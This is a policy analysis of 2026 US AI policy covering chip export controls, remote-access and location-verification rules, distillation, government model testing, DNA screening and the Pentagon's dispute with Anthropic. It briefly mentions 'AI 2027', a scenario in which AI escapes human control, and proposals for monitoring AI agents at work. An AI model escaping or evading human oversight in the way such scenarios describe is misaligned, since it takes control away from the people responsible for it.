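The US lead over China is much bigger in hardware than in AI models. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. No state transparency law could plausibly do as much damage to the US lead. Someone who fears losing the race should worry about chip sales at least as much as about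 California's AI regulation, but Sacks was among those pushing for the H200 sales, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*.

A lead of only six to nine months is surprisingly small if America really gets 20 times as much new computing power, which is also a problem for the Institute for Progress. Chinese developers have made their algorithms more efficient, rented chips abroad and trained their models on American models' answers. Computing power may matter less for building the best model than for serving millions of users and running many experiments at once.

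Evidence on adoption is mixed. ITIF president Castro writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, people downloaded new Chinese models more than new models from any other country. Download counts leave out most use of the leading American systems, which are generally not available to download. Castro also says that much of China's computing power sits unused, which suggests that Chinese companies lack customers for it or that the idle chips are too weak for demanding work.

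Regulation explains little of China's success in model downloads, which comes from its companies releasing open weights. A rule that discouraged American companies from releasing open weights would help China, so the think tanks' argument about competition with China is stronger against SB 1047's liability for modified copies of a model than against transparency laws.

### How the chip controls work

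US export rules score a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. A chip typically does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying that rate by the bit length gives about the same score for both.

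The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion. Their scores are therefore:

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The bank MUFG gives the same scores, rounded to 15,800 and 2,400, in MUFG's *Chip Wars* (2025).

The limits date from October 2023. According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the tightest controls cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and high performance per square millimeter, which stops a company from avoiding the limit by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones.

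| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Compared with the 4,800 limit | About half | 3.3 times |
| Compared with the 21,000 ceiling set in January 2026 | 11% | 75% |

The Institute for Progress says the H200 exceeds the threshold "by almost 10x", which is true for a threshold of 1,600 but not for one of 4,800. It also says the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, but the ratio is 6.7 by its own numbers.

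TPP is a rough guide to a chip's performance. Nvidia's newer GB300 performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so its score is 40,000 or 60,000 depending on the format. The score also leaves out memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, and the H20 is good value for some of this work despite its low score.

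A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), added a test for memory speed. The bureau is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. Suppose the Chinese company Alibaba wants H200s for a data center in China:

1. The H200 is over the 4,800 limit, so Nvidia has to apply for a license.
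2. Nvidia shows that the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. If it exceeded either figure, officials would presume that they should refuse.
3. Nvidia certifies that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Its total shipments of the H200 to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the US.
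4. Alibaba has to screen its own customers, and Nvidia has to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
5. Officials decide the application case by case.
6. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample, and then on to China.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff when they enter. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

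### The arguments over selling

The Institute for Progress favors tight controls because it thinks China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so each American chip would add to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one. The institute calculated in a December report that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more, a premium Beijing could subsidize. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Alec Stapp, the institute's co-founder, calling the exports a "massive own goal".

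The institute added a second argument in Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Factories were already making as many advanced chips as they could. Producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s because both use the same memory. Since a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the loss to American customers would be 1.7 times the gain to Chinese ones:

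(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7

This applies only to new production. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and the institute found only weak public evidence that American customers wanted them at the going price.

Several writers at the Foundation for American Innovation also want tighter controls. Samuel Hammond, its chief economist, attacked the 2025 agreement to resume H20 sales in an article titled "Trump's Misguided Chips Deal with China".

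ITIF accepts controls that keep advanced chips out of China's military. But ITIF (2025) said the block on the H20 "goes too far" because American chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how lower sales to China lead to less research. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024 because of controls on Huawei.

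The other half of ITIF's case is that export controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own. Five years ago, Chinese developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Castro argues that the controls gave them a reason to write for Huawei's chips instead, and that each customer Nvidia loses helps pay for Huawei's next chip. Brookings' *Ball game's over* describes an earlier case. After Washington cut Huawei off from American technology, the company returned in 2023 with a smartphone that ran on an advanced Chinese-made processor.

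The Cato Institute objects to export controls on free-trade grounds. It holds that the government needs a specific security reason to block a sale between a willing buyer and seller, and that general rivalry with another country isn't enough. Cato and ITIF often oppose the same controls, but ITIF could accept one that preserved America's lead without doing too much harm, while a free trader would still put the burden of proof on the government.

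By allowing chip exports in return for a 25% payment, the government has somewhat strengthened the case made by Cato's side. The payment doesn't make a chip less of a threat to national security, and if the chip isn't a threat, there is little reason to restrict it.

Some of AEI's work supports export controls on chipmaking equipment in particular. This position is narrower than opposing chip sales, and it is compatible with ITIF's view that Nvidia should sell finished chips, because a country that buys only finished chips still depends on the seller for more.

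### What happened to the H20 and H200

The Trump administration reversed itself twice in 2025. In April, it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion. In August, the administration allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20. On December 8, President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

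Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that the new rule could permit up to one million. For months, almost none arrived. The newsletter AI Central explains that Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licenses in July but deliveries were still negligible.

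The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only about 89,000 chips, so the sales figure can't include most of the Hong Kong stock.

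These results count slightly against both sides. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Progress had estimated that China would buy more than two million chips in a year without export restrictions. The orders show that it judged Chinese companies' demand well. But it expected large purchases partly because Beijing had not restricted chips as good as the H200, and Beijing soon did. The same report noted China's ban on the H20, so the institute had some warning.

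ITIF was right that China would try to replace American chips, and Castro points out that Chinese agencies resisted buying them even after Washington relaxed its rules. But this undermines his case for lifting the controls, which won't win back the market if Beijing refuses the chips anyway. The Institute for Progress had predicted that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, so Beijing's refusal doesn't show whether the controls caused its push for self-sufficiency.

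A better test is whether Chinese chips are filling the gap, and projections for 2026 suggest they are doing so much more in market share than in computing power. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese companies would supply 50% of China's AI chip market that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even if it made two million chips. Both can be true because half of a market that is short of chips may still be a small quantity.

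Huawei has also begun to look for customers abroad. *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treats Huawei's offer of about 2,000 AI chips to Egypt as a sign of confidence. The offer is tiny, but ITIF fears that such deals might eventually lead to the loss of other countries' markets.

ITIF's argument about lost revenue fits an ordinary market better than the market of 2026. In March, Nvidia's chief executive said he expected at least $1 trillion in sales of its two newest chip families through 2027 and that the company would still be short of supply. Nvidia can therefore sell almost everything it makes without China. It did lose money on chips it had already built for Chinese buyers, and the loss of Chinese sales will matter more if demand from American data centers falls.

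So far, the H200 decision has given China few chips and Nvidia modest revenue, mainly because of Beijing's choices. That could change quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that one million H200s would give Chinese labs about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. By that estimate, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much computing power as more than two years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate.

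### Renting chips and checking where they are

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. On November 19, 2026, a new rule restricted this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

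An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Beijing had been steering its companies' Nvidia purchases abroad, so the two governments, each for its own reasons, are now closing off both domestic and overseas purchases.

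Rules like these depend on knowing where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that Hammond called "A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling", would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers a second, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

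Maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look farther away. This check could still fail if someone copied the chip's secret code to a computer near the server. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy, so officials would have to follow up before accusing anyone.

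A free trader might prefer location checks to a ban because they burden honest buyers much less than a refused license does and reveal little about what the buyers are computing. But the checks would help only against smuggling and would not affect chips that the government has approved for sale.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left it out of the defense bill in December 2025, but the January rule similarly requires Nvidia to certify that sales to China won't hurt American orders. The Institute for Progress warned that the rule gives officials no method for checking this. Prices and order books are private, so the institute drafted questions for the bureau to ask. Without good answers, officials would largely have to take Nvidia's word.

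The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Dutch and Japanese companies build many of these machines, and since 2022 the US has worked with both countries to restrict sales to China, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Hammond and his colleague Daniel King called the bill "the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy" in an article listed by the Foundation for American Innovation.

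The think tanks make a good case that controls on chipmaking machines are important. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the US in 2026, assuming that America and its allies keep and strengthen those controls. AEI's estimate that China could make millions of high-end dies with its existing machines is less reassuring. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because a die is only part of a finished chip, which also needs advanced memory that China struggles to make. But if China solved the memory problem, its output could rise much faster than the Institute for Progress expects. Machines already in Chinese factories would still need parts and repairs, so a law that restricted servicing would do more than one that covered only new sales.

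### Copying models by distillation

Export controls on chips can't stop a developer from learning from an American model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the queries and a modest training run. Because the competitor doesn't need the original weights, even a Security Level 5 data center would not prevent this.

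The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 is meant to prevent unauthorized distillation. King gave technical help with the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Chip controls rarely attract that kind of agreement, likely in part because they reduce American companies' sales, while a ban on distillation protects the companies' products.

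The bill would still be hard to enforce. A developer in Beijing can send its questions through many accounts in other people's names, which at first looks like ordinary use. American courts have little power over a company with no assets in the United States, so the government would have to rely on sanctions or further export bans. How the bill defines the practice also matters for American companies. A start-up that saves a chatbot's answers to improve its own product is doing on a small scale what the bill is meant to stop, and free-market groups usually object to laws that leave small companies unsure what is legal.

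The Foundation for American Innovation's work on copyright makes its position more awkward. In 2025 its general counsel, Tim Hwang, filed a brief in the authors' lawsuit over the works Anthropic used to train its models. According to the foundation, the brief asked an appeals court to pause approval of a class action and warned that the case could harm investment in AI. Developers who trained on other people's writing without asking have a weaker moral claim when someone trains on their models' output. The two cases differ legally, because customers accept terms that forbid distillation, while readers of a book usually accept no such terms. But when a contract is broken, the injured company normally sues, and the case for involving the government rests on China.

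Sanctions would also come too late once a Chinese developer had released the distilled model's weights.

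## Security measures shared with AI safety organizations

The Institute for Progress (IFP) and several writers at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) want tight controls on chip exports, as do many AI safety organizations. The think tanks and safety organizations also agree on federal testing of frontier models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, published safety plans and whistleblower protection. Most of this agreement comes from FAI and IFP, and the libertarian groups have said much less about these measures.

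### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the widest support. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

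Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining of regulation "used under the guise of national security", but its main work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The center's latest name, CAISSI, follows a presidential order telling the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

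In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies. NIST's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, counts more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that nobody outside the companies had used. A voluntary test before release works roughly like this:

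1. The developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is able to do and not just what it refuses to do.
2. CAISI's staff test the model on tasks such as finding software flaws or planning laboratory work. Experts from other agencies can join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing takes place in classified facilities.
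3. The testers try different tools and instructions to get the model's best performance, then read its working to check that it didn't succeed by luck or fail because of a bad question.
4. CAISI tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to fix anything, and whether and when to release the model.

The fourth step is what makes the test voluntary in substance. CAISI cannot delay a model, however badly the test goes.

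NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list doesn't include loss of control over a model, which worries many AI safety researchers most, though the center has also published advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to NIST, a draft open for comment until February 2027 covers how to measure "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift is the right measure for weapons because a model that recites a textbook adds little danger if the attacker already has the textbook.

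### CAISI's budget and independence

The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a minimal center would need $26 million, and that one able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. Of the $84 million, about $25 million would go to developing tests and standards and $14 million to running tests and tracking the field. The estimate assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overhead. Frontier labs pay their best researchers far more, so even $84 million may be too low.

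The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but officials wrote it before Anthropic announced Mythos. Representative Jay Obernolte has said the center needs close to $100 million, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded center for extreme risks would cost $67 million to $155 million. In June the chairman of the House science committee, Brian Babin, backed amendments to raise CAISI's funding in a bill that would establish the center in law (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

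Groups on both sides have asked Congress to fund the center. In April 2026, IFP joined ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in urging House appropriators to fund it fully. FAI's Daniel King has also advocated more money for it, as Drayson notes in *Updates from the AI Team*. R Street's Thierer asked for the same in his 2025 testimony.

Supporters gave several reasons for backing Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's bill to authorize CAISI when the senators reintroduced it in February. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, collects their statements. Hodan Omaar of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation liked the bill's voluntary standards and wanted a competitive future for American AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said American leadership means nothing if people can't trust the models. But Brad Carson, ARI's president, talked mostly about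 staying ahead in the "global AI race", an argument much like ITIF's. Senators' offices collect endorsements to help pass bills, so these statements are a poor guide to what the endorsers fear.

More money wouldn't protect CAISI from White House interference. Its previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days before the administration reportedly forced him out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Reports in June said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published tests help American developers and had exposed security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

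*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, from the free-market National Taxpayers Union, warns that the government's ability to evaluate AI is growing faster than the rules that govern the evaluators. Both sides have reason to want those rules, since free-market groups don't want officials to use tests to punish a company they dislike and AI safety organizations don't want officials to bury a bad result.

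### Screening DNA orders

Scientists can order synthetic DNA online, and they have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from it. Screening is meant to stop people from buying the parts of a biological weapon this way. Suppose a customer orders a gene from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people:

1. The DNA company's software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and finds a match.
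2. A specialist checks whether the matching stretch is harmful, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.
3. The company checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the gene.
4. A vaccine laboratory with the right permits gets its order. Someone with a home address and no good explanation gets a refusal, and the company may alert the FBI.

The company should also keep a record of the order. An attacker can split a gene into fragments that look harmless alone, buy them from several companies and join them later. The records would help investigators trace the pieces.

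American law doesn't require gene synthesis companies to screen orders. The main companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen voluntarily, but Senator Ossoff's office (2026) points out that some providers may not check customers thoroughly or keep records. President Biden's 2023 AI order, since revoked, directed the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA.

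In June 2026 FAI and IFP organized an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (Quartz, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text and signatures. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Microsoft AI (Mustafa Suleyman), as well as biosecurity specialists and executives of DNA companies. NSCEB (2026), the national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 AI and national security leaders as signatories.

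The letter concedes that the evidence about today's danger is "genuinely mixed", but adds that AI systems already beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. This matches a 2025 test by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and the virologists 22%. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, so the result is a reason for concern but not a good measure of how many people could now make a weapon.

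Mandatory screening is prior regulation, since a company would have to check an order before shipping it. But it would cost little, because most large providers already do it, and a lawsuit could not undo the damage from a pandemic. Even Adam Thierer's exception for catastrophic, irreversible harm might cover it, although he would probably ask how likely the harm was.

His point about incumbents also applies. Twist Bioscience, whose chief executive signed the letter, already pays for screening, and a mandate would impose the same cost on cheaper rivals. The mandate can still be justified, because under a voluntary system a careless company can win customers from a careful one.

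A mandate would do little good if the screening is poor. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt of MIT, another signatory, and two colleagues ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. A law should therefore make companies prove that their screening works. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) says Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would turn the industry's best practices into a legal framework. Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at the foundation, has worked on screening proposals.

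The letter also invites states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws. The request is slightly odd because the coalition includes opponents of state AI laws, but it makes sense if Congress is slow and the states adopt the same text.

Among the other think tanks, only Mercatus is linked to the list, through the economist Alex Tabarrok, who holds a chair there. Nobody signed for Cato, R Street, the Abundance Institute, ITIF or AEI. A missing signature isn't evidence of opposition, since organizers choose whom to ask.

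### Transparency and whistleblowers

In October 2024, a few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in *Time*. Ball had opposed the bill and Kokotajlo had supported it. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he stood to lose most of his family's wealth. He later led the team that wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control.

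They asked for four things:

- Developers should tell the public when a model in development first shows a major new capability.
- They should publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow.
- They should publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, so that outsiders can criticize them.
- The law should protect employees who report serious wrongdoing or danger.

Each could support the list without giving up his view of regulation. Someone who thinks officials know too little to write good rules can see disclosure as a way for them to learn more first, while someone who expects AI to become dangerous quickly wants people outside the labs to find out in time. The second item on the list became the model specification in Ball's "Be It Enacted".

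AI whistleblowers need new legal protections because existing ones mostly cover employees who report illegal conduct. An engineer who thinks a model can help someone make a virus may have no crime to report, because training such a model is generally legal. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers across the country.

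Whistleblower protections are easy for a free-market group to accept because they create no licensing agency and give courts evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies can reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets or report ordinary disagreements as dangers. Protecting only reports made to regulators, Congress and internal channels would resolve most of the concern about trade secrets.

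### Private certification

Ball went further in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed that a government agency license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. The agency could revoke the license of a certifier that did its job badly.

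Developers would gain predictability, since nobody knows yet what courts will treat as reasonable care. Private certifiers could also pay technical experts more than the government does and update their standards faster than a legislature can. But developers would choose their certifier and would tend to prefer a lenient one. The legal protection would also remove part of the after-the-fact enforcement that the proposal is meant to improve on. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the fraudster, who may be abroad or penniless.

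Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gave private certifiers a much smaller role in its August framework. The group wants the government to test models and inspect each large developer from the start. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

Ball's views have also changed. By June 2026 he wanted government-certified auditors to check whether each lab follows its own safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The draft Great American AI Act includes similar audits. ARI also wants a check on whether the framework itself is good enough.

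### Positions on each measure

A dash means the sources in the last column give no position. The entries for FAI and R Street are based mainly on what individual writers have said, especially Ball and Thierer.

| Measure | FAI | IFP | ITIF | R Street | Cato | AI safety and biosecurity groups | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money or a legal charter for CAISI | Support | Support | Support | Support | – | Support: ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | Drayson; Institute for Progress; Senator Young's office; Thierer |
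| Mandatory DNA screening | Support | Support | – | – | – | Support: SecureBio | Foundation for American Innovation; Quartz |
| Published safety plans | Support | – | – | Oppose state laws | Support | Support: ARI | Ball's "Be It Enacted"; Thierer; Cato on the Great American AI Act; Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Whistleblower protection | Support | – | – | – | – | Support: Encode AI, Secure AI Project | Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal; the campaign for Utah's HB 286 |
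| Private certification in return for legal protection | Support | – | – | – | – | ARI accepts private checks only as a supplement | Ball's 2025 paper; Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Licensing or compulsory federal testing | Oppose | Oppose licensing | – | Oppose licensing | Oppose licensing | Support testing: ARI | Foundation for American Innovation; IFP's *Preparing for Launch*; Thierer's 2024 essay; Cato on an "FDA for AI"; Americans for Responsible Innovation |
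| A pause in AI development | Oppose | – | Oppose | – | – | Support: Future of Life Institute | Drayson; Center for Data Innovation; the institute's 2023 open letter |

### Where agreement ends

FAI and ARI both want CAISI to test frontier models before release, but disagree about what the tests are for. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that developers give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release. If the model could threaten critical systems, CAISI would warn the federal cybersecurity agency, whose director could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare.

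They doubted that the president could make such testing compulsory under current law. The most plausible authority, the Defense Production Act, lets officials gather information about industrial capacity, a much weaker power than forcing a company to hand over a model. They also thought that labs would cooperate to avoid blame for an attack, and that a voluntary system was most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". Soon afterwards, Ball joined OpenAI, which such a mandate would cover.

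This plan is well suited to a model whose danger passes once defenders have fixed their software, but less suited to one that helps people make pathogens, because two weeks' warning is too little time to develop a vaccine. It also relies on every developer's cooperation, and the company least worried about its reputation is the most likely to refuse.

Just Security called the lack of a mandate the main flaw in President Trump's June order on frontier models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, takes the opposite view because it fears that officials with coercive power would hold up models to extract political concessions, such as changes to what a chatbot says about federal policy.

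The disagreement is sharpest when a test finds a dangerous capability. Suppose CAISI concludes that a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, but the developer disagrees and wants to release it. Under a voluntary agreement, officials can warn other agencies and try to persuade the company. ARI's framework would give them binding powers. The voluntary approach works only if developers usually listen, which is plausible when the danger is obvious but less so when a rival is about to release a similar model.

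AI safety organizations also disagree with one another about pauses. The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, and in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Many other groups ask only for testing and binding standards. ITIF's Daniel Castro counts development pauses among the policies that risk holding back American companies (Center for Data Innovation). FAI's Blaine Dillingham argued against a pause in a public debate in Chicago.

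### Shared beliefs about risk

Support for the same measure is weak evidence of a shared belief about AI. The DNA letter says that screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Its signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and heads of companies trying to build superintelligence. A senator worried about Chinese models and an activist worried about American ones could both support CAISI.

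FAI's writers, however, share more of the safety organizations' beliefs than the label "deregulatory" suggests. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), Hammond wrote that AI systems may soon surpass people "in literally every cognitive domain" and called the period ahead "exciting, dangerous, and truly uncharted". Vinny Pimpale, another FAI researcher, argues that a large gap in AI capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence. In comments to CAISI, Dillingham and two colleagues proposed technical ways to monitor AI agents as they work, intervene when necessary and report incidents, a problem many AI safety researchers also work on.

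IFP also takes severe risks seriously, as its support for screening and secure data centers shows. Thierer has treated human extinction from AI as hypothetical and the controls proposed to prevent it as the more immediate danger. This difference probably explains some of the positions in the table, since FAI and IFP led the DNA screening campaign and the libertarian groups stayed out of it.

But it can't explain the dispute over mandatory testing, because Hammond and Ball expect very powerful AI and still prefer a light touch. They seem to differ from ARI mainly in which institutions they distrust. ARI thinks companies allowed to define safety for themselves will have no real standards. FAI's writers worry more about what a government could do if it controlled the most powerful technology, and Dillingham's main subjects are surveillance and the concentration of power.

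If CAISI published what it found and what each developer did about it, outsiders could see whether voluntary testing changes what companies release. CAISI has reportedly been told to stop publishing, which would make this impossible.

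## Responses to federal restrictions on AI models in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration gave the free-market think tanks much of what they wanted, including the repeal of President Biden's AI order and a campaign against state AI laws. In 2026 the administration excluded Anthropic from military contracts, pressed the company to limit access to one model, and forced it to withdraw two others. The think tanks that had welcomed the administration's policies mostly objected, including some that blame Anthropic for encouraging regulation.

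### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models, but its contract banned their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

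Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The think tanks that supported Anthropic made quite different arguments. Hwang and Roland (2026) wrote in FAI's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that Congress requires notice, a chance to respond and a finding that less intrusive measures won't work. They saw no evidence in the record that Hegseth had met these conditions, but they asked the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful power to exclude risky suppliers.

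Cato joined civil liberties groups in arguing that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Thomas Berry, Cato's constitutional studies director, said the Pentagon was retaliating because Anthropic would not change its model to produce the results officials wanted, according to the Cato Institute. In June, Cato signed a second brief, EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

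FAI's argument would let the Pentagon try again after following the proper procedure, while Cato's would rule out a decision meant to punish the company's views even if the Pentagon followed that procedure. Both briefs are stronger because the Pentagon could have bought another company's model instead.

Some of the administration's allies took its side. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* accuses Anthropic of wanting to be treated as the future of American power, but not when the country asks something of it.

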